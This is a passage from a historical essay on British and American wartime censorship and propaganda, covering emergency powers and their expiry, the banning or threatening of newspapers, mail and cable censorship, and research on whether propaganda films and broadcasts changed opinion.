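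On this evidence, the legal terms had little to do with when the two governments stopped using their wartime powers, and much more to do with which powers a later government could revive without asking the legislature. An American president today would need a new law to censor foreign mail as Roosevelt did, but could close radio stations by proclamation.

The legal terms explain even less about publicity. Publicity needed no emergency law, so the Central Office of Information did not depend on a grant of power that could expire. The nearest equivalent to a sunset clause was the annual budget, because an agency's money stops unless the legislature votes for it again. Congress used this rule against the Office of War Information in 1943.

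### The National Emergencies Act

In the 1970s Congress tried to give all of its emergency laws a proper ending. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four emergencies still in effect, according to Becky Little of History.com. Roosevelt declared the oldest, a banking emergency, in 1933, Truman declared one, and Richard Nixon declared two.

The U.S. *National Emergencies Act* (1976) ended the powers that depended on these declarations, but only after two years. In *Enrolled Bill H.R. 3884*, White House adviser Cannon explained to President Gerald Ford that the delay would leave time to pass permanent laws where the government needed them. For later emergencies, the Act requires the President to make a public declaration, which lapses after a year by default.

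The President can weaken the default by renewing the emergency himself. He needs only to issue a notice, whereas Britain's wartime ministers needed a vote of both Houses to continue. Congress must pass a joint resolution to stop him, according to the House Manual, and he can veto it. The original Act let Congress end an emergency without his signature, but Congress changed it after the Supreme Court ruled against votes of this kind in 1983. The ruling probably also made the similar clause on control of wires unenforceable.

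If 66 of 100 senators want to end an emergency and the President vetoes their resolution, the other 34 can keep the emergency going, because an override takes 67 votes. In the last stage of Ackerman's scheme, 21 opponents could end it.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list from June 2026, includes 33 emergencies that presidents declared between November 1979 and 14 September 2001. At least nine of these were still in effect in June 2026, including the first, which concerns Iran. Presidents revoked most of the others, sometimes replacing them with new ones. The Act's one-year default clearly ended only one, an emergency over Russian uranium that expired in 2013. By then a new declaration already protected the same property.

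About fifty national emergencies were in force in the United States in 2026. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the total at 48, and President Trump declared another in August (White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026). From 1981 to the start of Trump's second term, presidents declared about seven per four-year term, according to The Spokesman-Review, and Trump declared that many in his first month back in office.

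Renewing national emergencies has become routine in the United States. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, reported on one renewal in September. EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026) reported that in December the White House extended an emergency over drug trafficking for another year, although overdose deaths had fallen by 14 per cent. The law professor Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urged Congress in November to start imposing limits.

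These figures are better evidence that a sunset clause does little if the person who holds the power can extend it alone than they are evidence about controls on opinion. They do not mean that the United States has fifty emergency controls of that kind, since all but two of the 33 older declarations involved a law on economic powers, which presidents use mainly for sanctions against foreign governments and groups.

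### Governments that act without legal authority

Even a well-written limit works only if the government obeys it. In September 1942 Roosevelt told Congress to change the law on price controls by 1 October. Chan Robles' *Presidential Theory of the Commander-in-Chiefship in World War II* quotes his warning that if Congress failed, "I shall accept the responsibility, and I will act". Congress passed a new law at the start of October, so he never had to carry out the threat. But he had claimed that his duty to win the war could justify acting without Congress.

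Some wartime control over news had no legal terms. For example, the minister's control over the BBC rested on its promise to obey him. The secret interception of telegrams also continued after the American censors' legal authority ended.

A supporter of sunset clauses can reply that legal limits still make such conduct harder. Once a power has lapsed, officials who want to keep using it usually need help from companies or other departments, which have a lawful reason to refuse. The officials may also have to hide their use of the power, which limits how widely they can use it. This argument is stronger for press censorship, which editors notice at once, than for reading private messages, which the people affected may never discover.

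## How much compulsion lay behind voluntary censorship

The treatment of the few editors who refused the censors, and of private people who said the wrong thing in conversation or in a letter, is the best guide to how much force the two governments held in reserve, because editors who complied never tested it. The governments gave up a great deal of power in 1945 if they could close newspapers and jail people for gloomy talk, but little if they had only been asking for favours.

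### What the British regulations allowed

On 20 September 1939, nine days after police seized newspapers over the news of British troops in France, Sir Richard Acland asked in the Commons what sanctions the MOI had over the press. Sir Edward Grigg, answering for the ministry, named two rules, according to Hansard (1939). Defence Regulation 3 covered information useful to the enemy, and part of Regulation 39B let the government make orders preventing or restricting any publication that might harm the defence of the country or the war effort. Grigg said the minister had not used the power in Regulation 39B because the government wanted to avoid compulsory press censorship if it could.

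Within days of the outbreak of war, ministers therefore had the legal power to impose compulsory censorship, but they chose not to use it. Radcliffe's claim that no regulation in operation let the government prohibit a news item is true only if unused powers are excluded. Acland recalled a promise that the government would make no press regulations under the Emergency Powers Act. Grigg replied that the promise had applied only until war broke out, but by his own account the government had made both rules before Britain declared war on 3 September.

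The original regulations would also have made it an offence to try to influence public opinion in a way likely to harm the war effort, as Sir John Anderson, then Home Secretary, later explained in Hansard (1940). MPs attacked the rule on 31 October 1939 as a means of suppressing minority views, and the government cut it back drastically.

Anderson returned with a narrower version, Regulation 2C, on 9 May 1940. It covered the "systematic publication" of matter calculated to stir up opposition to fighting the war to a successful end. The Home Secretary first had to send a written warning. If the publisher persisted, the Attorney General could agree to a prosecution, and a court could impose seven years' penal servitude, a £500 fine or both. Defendants could avoid conviction by showing that they had not intended to stir up opposition and had no reasonable cause to think they would.

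Germany invaded France and the Low Countries the next day. On 29 May the government added Regulation 2D, which covered the same kind of material but required no warning or trial. If the Home Secretary was satisfied that a newspaper was systematically publishing such material, he could ban the paper and any replacement under another name.

| Regulation | What it covered | Who decided | Known use |
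|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (August 1939) | Information useful to the enemy | A court | No more than half a dozen prosecutions of newspapers |
| 2C (May 1940) | Systematic publication against the war | A court, after a warning from the Home Secretary | Not used to prosecute the *Daily Worker* or *Daily Mirror* |
| 2D (May 1940) | Systematic publication against the war, in newspapers | The Home Secretary alone | *Daily Worker* and *The Week* banned; *Daily Mirror* threatened |
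| 39BA (June 1940) | Statements likely to cause alarm or despondency | A court | 74 cases by late July 1940 |

The Labour MP Sydney Silverman tried to have Regulation 2D annulled on 31 July. He argued that it gave the Home Secretary no new power over content, but made him "the sole judge in his own case". Other members asked for a right of appeal after a ban had taken effect, so that an appeal would not delay the government in an emergency. Wilfrid Roberts, a Liberal, thought the real power lay in the threat. The big national dailies would be safe, he said, but the editor of a small local paper would not know whether he dared report a town councillor's remarks. Hansard records that the motion failed by 98 votes to 60.

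Anderson defended Regulation 2D on narrow grounds. According to Lord Nathan, who quoted him in a later debate (Hansard, *Freedom of the Press*), Anderson had thought 2C "fully adequate" until the fall of the Low Countries, and he wanted something faster in case "the direst peril" came to Britain. MPs therefore had good reason to think they were keeping a power for use during an invasion.

### Prosecutions for gloomy talk

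Regulation 39BA, dated 11 June 1940, could be used against people who had published nothing. Anderson assured MPs that no prosecution could begin without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions (Hansard, 1940), but he still counted 74 cases within about six weeks (Hansard, *Restrictive Regulations*). The Labour MP Reginald Sorensen complained that many of the penalties were "vindictive and un-British".

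The MOI helped with at least one prosecution of this kind. The historian Fox describes the trial of a man named House at Mansfield that June, under a separate rule on false statements. House had repeated a rumour about the broadcasts of "Lord Haw-Haw", the English-language propagandist on German radio. He said he had not meant to harm anyone. An MOI official testified about the enormous number of such rumours reaching the ministry.

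The ministry's own observers recorded the effect of the prosecutions. A secret morale report of 17 July, reproduced by MOI Digital, quoted someone saying, "I'm afraid to open my mouth." People were talking about a 74-year-old man prosecuted for saying he thought Hitler would win. MOI Digital's *Daily Report on Morale* (1940) for 26 July called the prosecutions a general topic of conversation. They were apparently better known than the Silent Column, the ministry's publicity campaign against careless and depressing talk, which fewer than one in ten workers at a large aircraft factory had heard of.

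Time's *Great Britain to Preserve a Way of Life* described a "people's revolt" in Parliament and the press. On 23 July Churchill told MPs that the government did not want "to make crimes out of silly vapourings" and that he had asked Anderson to review every sentence for loose or defeatist talk, but he refused to withdraw the regulation (Hansard, 1940). By 8 August Anderson had reduced or cancelled the penalties of 13 people (Hansard, 1940).

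Protest thus softened the use of the power within weeks but did not remove it. People could still go to prison for what they said long after the invasion scare. In March 1942 Lord Vansittart, a former head of the Foreign Office, told the Lords that a widow in Hove had just been sentenced to a month in prison for saying that Russia would probably fail to hold the next German offensive. He pointed out that the Duke of Bedford had printed the same opinion in his own magazine, and asked why the government had not suppressed it.

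### The ban on the *Daily Worker*

The *Daily Worker*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had opposed the war since the end of September 1939. On 21 January 1941 Herbert Morrison, the Labour politician who had succeeded Anderson as Home Secretary, used Regulation 2D to ban it and *The Week*, a newsletter with a similar policy. In Hansard's *Daily Worker and The Week Suppression*, he said he objected to the paper's settled policy of persuading readers they had nothing to gain from victory, rather than to any particular article. He said he had warned the paper the previous July and it had not changed.

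Morrison admitted that the propaganda had little prospect of success. Aneurin Bevan, a Labour MP who supported the war and detested the *Daily Worker*'s line, made this his main point in a Commons debate a week after the ban. According to Hansard, he argued that Britain had come through months of bombing with the paper on sale, so it could hardly be undermining morale. He also objected that the government had obtained 2D by talking about invasion and was now using it when no invasion was under way.

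Morrison replied that 2C was too slow. After a warning he would have to watch the paper for three or four weeks, and the case might then take up to four months in the courts. Even a conviction would punish only individuals, and the owners could hire another printing press the next day. He told the House that the government still intended the emergency powers to vanish "with the advent of victory and peace".

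Bevan's motion failed by 323 votes to 6, and the House then approved the ban by 297 to 11. A few weeks later, Mander suggested that newspapers should be able to appeal to the courts while a ban stayed in force. The government refused, partly because it wanted the Commons to give its verdict early, according to Hansard (1941). But the Commons was a weak substitute for a court, because nearly every party was in the government and, as Bevan pointed out, the January vote had been whipped.

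British communists began to support the war after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. A month later the Labour MP George Strauss asked Morrison to lift the ban. Hansard (1941) records that Morrison refused because he would not relax "a safeguard" against a paper with such a history. He kept the ban until 26 August 1942, fourteen months after the invasion had removed the reason he first gave for it, and the paper reappeared that autumn.

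### The threat to the *Daily Mirror*

The *Daily Mirror* was a much bigger target. It sold about 1.9 million copies a day and supported the war, but it was rude about the people running it. On 6 March 1942 it printed a cartoon by Philip Zec of a torpedoed sailor clinging to wreckage, with a caption announcing a penny rise in the price of petrol. Ministers thought it accused them of letting sailors die for oil companies' profits. According to the government's own reports on public opinion, few people read it that way, and many took it as an attack on wasting petrol.

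According to the media historian Hodgson in *It Makes Me Spit*, Churchill wanted to close the *Mirror*. Morrison instead called in its editor and editorial director and reminded them of the *Daily Worker*. He told them that if he closed the *Mirror*, it would be for a long time, and that the government would act "with a speed that will surprise you".

On 19 March he repeated the warning in Parliament and explained how he read Regulation 2D. Hansard's *Daily Mirror Cartoon* reports him saying that it covered writing that spread defeatism even if the writer had no wish to harm the war effort. "The test is what effect his words may be expected to produce," he said. A publisher could have used innocent intentions as part of a defence under 2C but not under 2D, where the minister whose government the paper had insulted would judge the likely effect.

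Newspapers that had accepted the ban on the *Daily Worker* protested against the threat to the *Mirror*. The *Manchester Guardian* had said of the communist paper, "We can well spare it," but called the threat to the *Mirror* authoritarian. Among the major national dailies, only the *Daily Telegraph* clearly took Morrison's side, although The Spectator's *Government and Press* (1942) argued that the outcry was premature because he had only issued a warning. Mass Observation, a social research organisation, questioned 200 people and found 51 per cent against the warning and 29 per cent in favour. The sample was small, but Churchill was also hearing objections from Labour and Liberal MPs and from Lord Beaverbrook, and he let the matter drop.

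The *Mirror* did not win outright. Hodgson cites another historian's judgment that it "minded its ways without quite mending them". It went on attacking inefficiency, but less than in the spring of 1942. Its best-known columnist, William Connor, stopped writing and joined the army. Hansard (1942) records one MP in the Commons comparing 2D to the stocks, with the *Mirror* in the front seat and the rest of the press invited to take note.

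Small papers took note as well. *War-Time Restrictions On Publication*, an editorial in the *Socialist Standard*, the journal of a small anti-war party, told readers that the journal could not print everything it wanted to about the war. It also quoted Morrison as saying that he had left the pacifist *Peace News* alone because it had few readers and because MPs had made it clear in 1939 that they did not want to make pacifist opinions a crime. But he was having *Peace News* watched. The *Socialist Standard* censored itself without a ban or a prosecution, so a count of bans and prosecutions understates the effect of the regulations.

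### American newspapers that went too far

Byron Price's office had no comparable power over American newspapers, but other departments could act against them. On 7 June 1942, just after the American victory at Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the navy had known the make-up of the Japanese fleet in advance. The Japanese might have concluded from the report that the Americans were reading their naval code. The Justice Department began an inquiry.

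Price wrote to Attorney General Francis Biddle about the case on 20 June. He blamed the navy, which had failed to make the *Tribune*'s correspondent promise to submit his articles. Price's office would have sent the story to the navy for a decision if the paper had asked, as it had done with other dispatches by the same man, but nothing had obliged the paper to ask. Price had since added a request that newspapers withhold the identity and location of enemy ships unless the government announced them.

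Price had also held back the printed code until he could discuss Biddle's proposals for it. One of them, he wrote, might mean "crossing the bridge from voluntary to involuntary censorship", and the whole code would then need a different form. Price thus treated compulsion as a separate system that would need its own rules. That August a grand jury in Chicago declined to indict anyone at the *Tribune*. The story was dangerous because it threatened the secrecy of the navy's codebreaking, but the navy's unwillingness to discuss that work in court protected the newspaper.

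Publications that relied on the post were more exposed to compulsion. In April 1942 the Post Office barred *Social Justice*, the magazine of the anti-Semitic radio priest Charles Coughlin, from the mails as seditious, and the magazine soon closed. The government used the Espionage Act of 1917, so it needed neither the press code nor new wartime powers. The Justice Department also considered sedition charges against Black newspapers that were attacking segregation. Attorney General Francis Biddle brought none after meeting John Sengstacke, publisher of the *Chicago Defender*, in June 1942, but Sengstacke now knew the department had considered them.

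The American government therefore had a power similar to Britain's Regulation 2D over magazines that needed cheap postage, but much less power over rich city newspapers with their own delivery trucks. In both countries, the publications the government actually stopped were small or widely disliked.

### Film scripts and export permits

OWI had no authority over film studios. Its staff in Hollywood read scripts and suggested changes, which a studio could ignore. But the Office of Censorship controlled film exports, and it consulted OWI's overseas staff about which pictures would harm the country's reputation abroad. A studio that rejected OWI's advice could still show its film to Americans, but it risked losing foreign sales.

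Suppose a film cost $1 million to make and would earn $900,000 at home and $400,000 abroad. The studio would make $300,000 if it had permission to export the film and lose $100,000 if it didn't. Changing a few pages of the script before filming would cost almost nothing, so the studio would have a strong reason to listen to OWI early.

Neither agency could have applied this pressure alone. OWI had opinions about what films should contain but could not block a film, while the censors' legal power was meant for communications crossing the border. Together they could influence what was shown in American cinemas, because studios generally made one version of a film for audiences at home and abroad. Congress's attack on OWI's domestic work in 1943 did not end the arrangement, since the overseas staff kept their funding and went on reading scripts. The planners of 1941 had separated censorship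 from publicity to prevent such a combination.

### Letters, cables and telephone calls

The inspection of international mail and cables was compulsory. According to McDaniel, more than a million letters a day passed through the Office of Censorship's postal stations, which had over 10,000 employees at their peak. Censors first checked the destination and return addresses against a watch list and examined any letter that matched, but they did not open all the mail. New examiners started work after little more than a week's training. Together, the examiners could read over a hundred languages.

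Censors sat in the cable companies' operating rooms and could pass, delay, reword, cut or suppress a message. The rules were broad because almost anything could be a code. One censor insisted on the full name of a sender in London who had signed himself "George", and the reply identified him as George Rex of Buckingham Palace. In August 1943 the American and British censors agreed to ban transatlantic flower orders by cable, in case the type or number of flowers carried a hidden meaning.

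Other people could be punished for breaking the rules. A man at Pearl Harbor who tried to disguise his travel dates in a cable to friends was fined $200. FBI agents visited parents whose sons had mailed secret-ink messages to other members of their clubs, because the censors could not tell these from a spy's. The censors did catch spies, including Ernest Lehmitz, who ran a boarding house for sailors on Staten Island and wrote to German contacts in invisible ink. In 1943 a court sentenced him to thirty years in prison.

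The telephone rules covered more than military secrets. Callers to foreign countries could at first speak only English, French, Spanish or Portuguese, and they could not criticise the American armed forces. A censor could cut off the call if they did. In his press code, Price asked editors to withhold facts but did not restrict their opinions, yet his office made the ban on criticising the armed forces compulsory in these private conversations.

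### Consent, threat and the number of owners

The low number of prosecutions does not show why editors complied, because a convincing threat and sincere agreement would both keep it low. The American codes come closest to a fair test because Price's office could not punish anyone. Most of the thousands of newspapers and radio stations it dealt with still withheld the military secrets it asked them to. Editors had sons and readers in the armed forces, and no obvious reason to help enemy submarines find troopships. They probably complied on military facts mostly because they agreed with the restrictions.

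Consent explains less about why papers limited the opinions they published. Morrison shut down the *Daily Worker*, the *Mirror* became more careful after he threatened it, and the *Socialist Standard* held back for fear of the regulations. Censorship of overseas letters and calls was compulsory throughout the war.

Britain's newspapers had few owners, which made pressure easier to apply. On the day he banned the *Daily Worker*, Morrison met the newspaper proprietors and then the national editors before Parliament knew of the ban. Bevan also told the Commons that the Lord Privy Seal, then Clement Attlee, had earlier told the owners of the *Mirror* and the *Sunday Pictorial* that their general line was subversive. But the owners could also protest together, and in March 1942 they helped to save the *Mirror*. America's thousands of editors kept secrets too, so a government does not need a handful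 of owners for that, though it may need them to soften criticism quietly.

Radcliffe's picture of a ministry without power is therefore fair to the MOI but misleading about the British government as a whole, because the Home Secretary could close a newspaper. He used that power and resisted every request to allow appeals to a court. Giving it up was a substantial surrender, but that depended on what happened to the Defence Regulations, not on the closure of the MOI.

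## Whether wartime propaganda changed what people thought

How much Britain and the United States gave up in 1945 depends partly on how well their propaganda had worked. Closing an office whose posters changed few minds is weak evidence of restraint, because the government loses little. The evidence would be stronger if the office had reliably changed opinion, since ministers could have used it at the next election.

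Ministers' beliefs also matter, because a government that stops using propaganda it wrongly thinks is powerful still shows restraint. At the start of the war, ministers had little evidence of its effects. American research had found that films influenced children immensely, and people generally assumed that adults responded just as strongly. But according to Documentary News Letter (1940), a British film journal, there was no scientific evidence on adults. The US Army then produced some, but its researchers did not publish their book until 1949, after both governments had closed their agencies.

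### The *Why We Fight* experiments

Early in 1942 General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra to make a series of films explaining to recruits why they were fighting. Capra made seven films of about 50 minutes each, titled *Why We Fight*, and hundreds of thousands of men saw them in training. The War Department assumed that the films would teach recruits the facts, and that knowing the facts would make them more willing to accept the sacrifices of war.

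The psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield reported the tests of this assumption in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). According to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, the main test involved 4,200 soldiers, half of whom saw *The Battle of Britain*, a film about the air war of 1940. The researchers chose whole companies rather than individuals, and paired companies whose men were similar in age, region of birth and Army test scores. Of these men, 3,000 answered questionnaires before and after the showing. The other 1,200 answered only afterwards, so an earlier questionnaire could not have influenced them.

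The soldiers did not know they were part of a test of the film. Staff told them the questionnaire was a general survey of soldiers' opinions and mixed in unrelated questions. The men answered a second version about a week after the film, with "REVISED" printed at the top to explain why they had to fill it in again. They gave no names, and no officers were present. A gap of six percentage points between the two groups was enough to rule out chance.

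| Answer | Had not seen the film | Had seen the film | Gap in points | Gap as a share of those left to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew why the Germans failed to bomb British planes on the ground | 21% | 78% | 57 | 72% |
| Said British resistance had prevented an invasion | 48% | 70% | 22 | 42% |
| Said the Germans bombed Britain in order to invade and conquer it | 43% | 58% | 15 | 26% |
| Thought unconditional surrender important | 60% | 62% | 2 | 5% |
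| Wanted to join the fighting overseas | 38% | 41% | 3 | 5% |

The last column adjusts for the men who would have given the film's answer without seeing it. For example, among men who had not seen the film, 52 per cent did not credit British resistance with preventing an invasion. The gap of 22 points is about 42 per cent of that 52 per cent.

The film taught facts very well and was fairly successful at conveying the interpretations it argued for directly, but it had little effect on broader attitudes. Men who saw it were seven percentage points more likely than those who had not to think that the British were doing all they could to win, but on several similar questions the gap was only two or three points. On resentment of the enemy, the gap was between one and four points. The film had no measurable effect on willingness to fight, which the Army ultimately wanted to increase. The other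 films the researchers tested had much the same effects.

Hovland and his colleagues suggested that newspapers and newsreels had already given recruits the attitudes that the films promoted, so the films had little left to change. That could explain the results on the British, but it explains the results on fighting poorly, because 62 per cent of the men who had not seen the film did not want to go overseas. Many of them had probably already heard the case for the war, but fear of death or pressure from their families may have mattered more.

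The men did not reject the film as propaganda. About 65 per cent thought it gave a true picture, 33 per cent thought it essentially true but sometimes one-sided, and 2 per cent thought it untrue. More than a quarter wrote that its purpose was to raise their morale or make them want to fight, but these men still tended to like it.

These results are the best wartime evidence that official propaganda was weaker than its critics feared. But they measure the effect of one more film on men who had already lived through months or years of war news and official messages. Any change those earlier messages made to the men's attitudes would have been present in both groups, so the comparison would have missed it. The researchers did test for a cumulative effect by showing *The Nazis Strike* and *Divide and Conquer* two days apart. The results were very similar to those for a single film, which suggests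 that the effect on attitudes did not build up, at least over two showings.

### Different audiences

Men with more schooling learned more from the films. On a 29-question test of facts, those who had been to college averaged 54.2 per cent after seeing the films, against 16.3 per cent for those who had finished only grade school. Changes of opinion followed a less regular pattern. Lowery and De Fleur conclude that propaganda swayed the less educated more easily, because these men sometimes changed their minds on the basis of very few facts. The Social Science Research Council, which sponsored the book, summarized the results more cautiously in 1949, saying that education made some changes of opinion more likely and others less likely.

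In 1945 the researchers tested how to persuade recruits that the war against Japan would be long. They first interviewed 200 men to collect the arguments for expecting a short war, then prepared two radio talks. One gave only the reasons to expect a long war, while the other also included some of the opposing arguments. According to the Council, the two-sided talk worked better on men who had initially disagreed and on the better educated. It worked least well on less educated men who already agreed, and may have put some of them off. A single film or talk for the whole Army could not suit all these men, which partly explains the weak results for *Why We Fight*.

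### Opinions nine weeks later

The researchers also tested whether the effects of *The Battle of Britain* lasted. They compared 900 men who answered the second questionnaire after about a week with 500 who answered it after nine weeks. Half the men in each group had seen the film. Viewers tested after nine weeks remembered only about half as many of its facts as those tested after one week.

The researchers expected the changes in opinion to fade too. The changes did fade on about a third of the 15 opinion questions, but the film's effect was larger after nine weeks on more than half of them. Hovland and his colleagues called this delayed increase the sleeper effect. If it occurred generally, propaganda would be more powerful than the early tests suggested, and a government that judged its campaigns after a week would underestimate them.

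One of their explanations was that viewers at first discounted a message because they distrusted its source, then forgot the source and kept the message. The Army data gave this some support, because the film changed opinions less among men who thought its purpose was propaganda. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested the idea by giving Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. After subtracting shifts the other way, articles attributed to trusted sources shifted opinion in the intended direction in 23 per cent of cases, and those attributed to distrusted sources in 6.6 per cent. An article on atomic submarines produced a net shift of 36 per cent when attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and none when attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The students learned the facts about equally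 well from both kinds of source.

Later researchers had trouble reproducing the delayed increase. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, failed to reproduce it in seven attempts with 656 people in all. They also objected that the Army finding rested on only some of the opinion questions, and that Hovland and his colleagues had given no rule for predicting which ones would show it. With 15 questions, a few could have shown an increase by chance.

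Thirty years later, *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined the available studies and found that the effect occurs when the message is persuasive in itself and people distrust the source enough to limit the message's influence at first. The increase in persuasion was larger when people learned about the unreliable source after the message. The Army result therefore suggests that a warning about the source can wear off before the message does, not that propaganda generally grows stronger with time. A government that conceals its part in a message, as the MOI did with some feature films, avoids the initial distrust.

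### How Britain monitored opinion

The MOI had two ways of finding out what the public thought, and neither was an experiment. Its Home Intelligence division reported on the general mood daily from May to late September 1940, then weekly from October until the end of 1944. According to MOI Digital's *User Guide*, the early reports relied on Mass Observation, conversations held by staff in the regional offices, and volunteers in London. The ministry later extended its network of volunteers to the whole country and added information from police duty rooms, BBC reports on listeners, and questionnaires issued by the newsagent W. H. Smith.

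Britain's Ministry of Information used reports from the postal and telephone censors, so the inspection of private communications helped the government understand the audience for its publicity as well as catch spies and leaks.

One issue of the Ministry of Information's *Home Intelligence Division Weekly Report* warned that there were "no absolutes" in assessing public feeling, and that each issue made sense only in comparison with the others. Even a reliable comparison could not isolate the effect of propaganda. If people became more cheerful in a week when the ministry launched a campaign and the army won a battle, the report could record the change but not how much each event had contributed to it. In the summer of 1940, when courts were punishing people for gloomy talk, some people may also have hidden their doubts from anyone who seemed official.

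The Wartime Social Survey, whose interviewers the press had called "Cooper's Snoopers", used more systematic methods. Its paid investigators put the same questions to representative samples, usually for a government department that wanted to plan a policy or find out whether one was working. Much of this work was about food. According to MOI Digital, the survey carried out forty investigations into eating habits and attitudes to wartime food measures between February 1942 and October 1943. The survey's *Publicity Media* (1943) brought together three short inquiries that the ministry had commissioned for itself. They covered attitudes to the presentation of news, to government instructions, and to *Desert Victory*, the ministry's film about the war in North Africa.

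A survey of this kind can show how many people had noticed a campaign and how many were following its advice. Working out how many did so because of the campaign requires a similar group that had not encountered it, and for most national campaigns no such group existed.

### Potatoes and morale

The Silent Column campaign of 1940 seems to have gone largely unnoticed, since few workers at the aircraft factory had heard of it. That was only one workplace, and some workers may have seen the advertisements without remembering the name. If people did become more careful about what they said, fear of prosecution is a likelier reason than the campaign.

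After long pamphlets and "preachy posters" had failed, the ministry under Brendan Bracken moved away from telling people what they must and must not do, according to Military History Matters. Its new campaigns relied more on comedy and the public's good sense, and they began to reach people.

Radcliffe cared more about a campaign's subject than its tone. He accepted short campaigns for practical ends, such as saving coal, but denied that the ministry had any guardianship over citizens' morale. In the account reproduced by MOI Digital, he wrote that "to claim it is to lose the power to obtain it". The Army's results are consistent with this. Recruits learned what the film taught them, but a film meant to make them want to fight did not.

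In his chapter on the ministry's own films, also on MOI Digital, Radcliffe described the same difference. He considered some of the instructional films for health, farming and civil defence highly successful, partly because their specialised audiences already wanted the information. He thought most films made to publicise a government theme left no real impression, and that departments were so pleased to see their subject on screen that they did not ask whether anyone would remember it. He made exceptions for *Desert Victory* and *Target for Tonight*, which is about a bomber crew.

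These were an administrator's impressions, and Radcliffe had no control groups. The Army's test of a map-reading film suggests that even instruction had modest effects. Men who had seen no film averaged 39.5 per cent on a test, compared with 46.6 per cent for those who had seen it and 48.2 per cent for those who had instead seen still pictures with a lecture.

It is also hard to tell how well practical campaigns worked in wartime, because shortages pushed people in the same direction as the posters. Someone who ate more potatoes in 1942 may have been following the government's advice, or may have found little else to buy. Better measurements exist for a campaign from the First World War, when the American government urged the public to lend it money by buying Liberty Bonds. *‘Invest!’* (Brunet, Hilt and Jaremski, 2025) uses differences in how the bond drives were run to estimate that about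 20 per cent fewer households would have owned stocks in the late 1960s without the drives.

NBER's *Liberty Bond Drivers Had Long-Lived Effects on Investor Behavior* reports that about 29 per cent of households owned stocks in 1967–71, against a predicted 23 per cent without the drives. In 1948–50 the figures were about 15 and 11 per cent. The effect appeared only among people who had lived through the campaign, not among younger people in the same counties, so a local taste for investment does not explain it.

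A government campaign could therefore change behaviour for half a century. But officials had wanted to pay for a war, not to create shareholders, and buyers may have learned more from owning a bond than from the slogans. The study supports Radcliffe's view that publicity can get people to do practical things, but it does not show that publicity changed what people thought about the war.

### BBC broadcasts to Italy and Germany

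Economists have recently found ways to estimate the effects of wartime radio without running an experiment. The main difficulty is that people who listen to a station may already agree with it, so researchers look for differences in reception unrelated to listeners' politics.

*War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) used sunspots to estimate the effect of BBC radio in Italy when German forces and Italian fascists controlled much of the country. The broadcasts reached Italy by bouncing off the upper atmosphere, so reception varied from month to month with the number of sunspots. The study found that BBC radio had a strong effect on political violence linked to the resistance. In a 2017 version, Gagliarducci and colleagues wrote that the broadcasts were important in co-ordinating resistance but had no lasting role in motivating the population against the regime. The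 BBC, like the Army film, was apparently better at giving people useful information than at changing what they wanted.

In *Bombs, Broadcasts, and Resistance*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues studied opposition inside Germany by combining records of treason trials with data on the bombing of more than 900 towns and cities. They used the weather to separate the effects of bombing from other differences between places. There was noticeably more opposition in heavily bombed towns, and fighter pilots from bombed cities performed worse after the raids. They concluded that both bombing and BBC broadcasts undermined support for the Nazis. But treason trials are an imperfect measure of opposition, because their number also depends on how hard the police were looking.

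Both studies measured what people did under a dictatorship, where a foreign broadcast might be the only alternative to the regime's news. British and American civilians could compare official messages with a largely private press, so the results may not apply to them. The evidence that propaganda worked is stronger for foreign audiences, and governments were slower to give up propaganda aimed at them after 1945. The United States closed most of its publicity for Americans but kept its overseas broadcasting, and Britain also kept publicity abroad.

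Survey experiments usually find larger effects on support for war than the Army did. *Pre-war experimental evidence that Putin's propaganda elicited strong support for military invasion* (2023), a study of Russians, reviewed earlier experiments. Most changed support for war by about 7 to 14 percentage points, although individual results ranged from about 5 to 33. But people risk nothing by supporting a war in a survey, and some of these experiments used invented countries. Hovland's recruits, by contrast, answered a week after the film, and the Army could have sent them to fight in the war they were asked about.

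### News that nobody saw

All these methods compare people who received a message with people who did not. *From Alien to Citizen*, a study of George Creel's committee in the First World War, does this by using the chance cancellation of campaign events in some cities. Censorship rarely allows such a comparison, because when it succeeds nobody outside the government receives the news.

Neither the Army experiments nor Home Intelligence could measure how censorship affected opinion, because the people they studied had all formed their opinions from censored news. Suppose 60 per cent of the public supports a military campaign, but only 45 per cent would if newspapers had printed everything they knew about its casualties. If researchers showed a patriotic film to half of a sample and support in that half rose to 62 per cent, they would correctly report that the film had raised support by two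 points. Comparing the two halves would not reveal that censorship had already raised support by fifteen points in both.

Historians can sometimes find out what censors removed. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) looked for signs of censorship in how often newspapers reported deaths. Such reports dropped sharply in Italy in the later years of the war. In the *New York Times* they rose from 2.02 per cent in 1938 to 2.50 per cent in 1940, before America entered the war, and the study found no sign that censorship affected the paper's reporting of deaths at home. But counting articles can miss important omissions. Until September 1943, American newspapers could report that soldiers had died but could not publish photographs of American soldiers killed in combat.

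Nobody can now measure how Americans would have felt about the war if they had seen those photographs from the start. The weak results of the film experiments suggest that the two governments gave up little when they cut publicity at home, but that conclusion doesn't extend to censorship, which may have done far more to shape opinion.

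## What continued in secret after 1945

The wartime agencies' closing dates come from public orders and ministers' statements, so they cover only work the two governments admitted to. American officials went on copying international telegrams for thirty years after wartime censorship ended. Britain created a department that supplied journalists with anti-communist material and hid its source. The United States also kept plans, and later a headquarters, for censoring the press in a future war.

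The British department is the most relevant case to opinion control because covert propaganda, in which a government hides its part in a message, is the only one of the three activities that acts directly on what people believe. Copying telegrams is surveillance, which cannot change the minds of people who don't know about it, and a standby plan has no effect until someone activates it. The American copying of telegrams, however, shows most clearly how a wartime power could outlive its legal basis.

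### The Army's visit to New York

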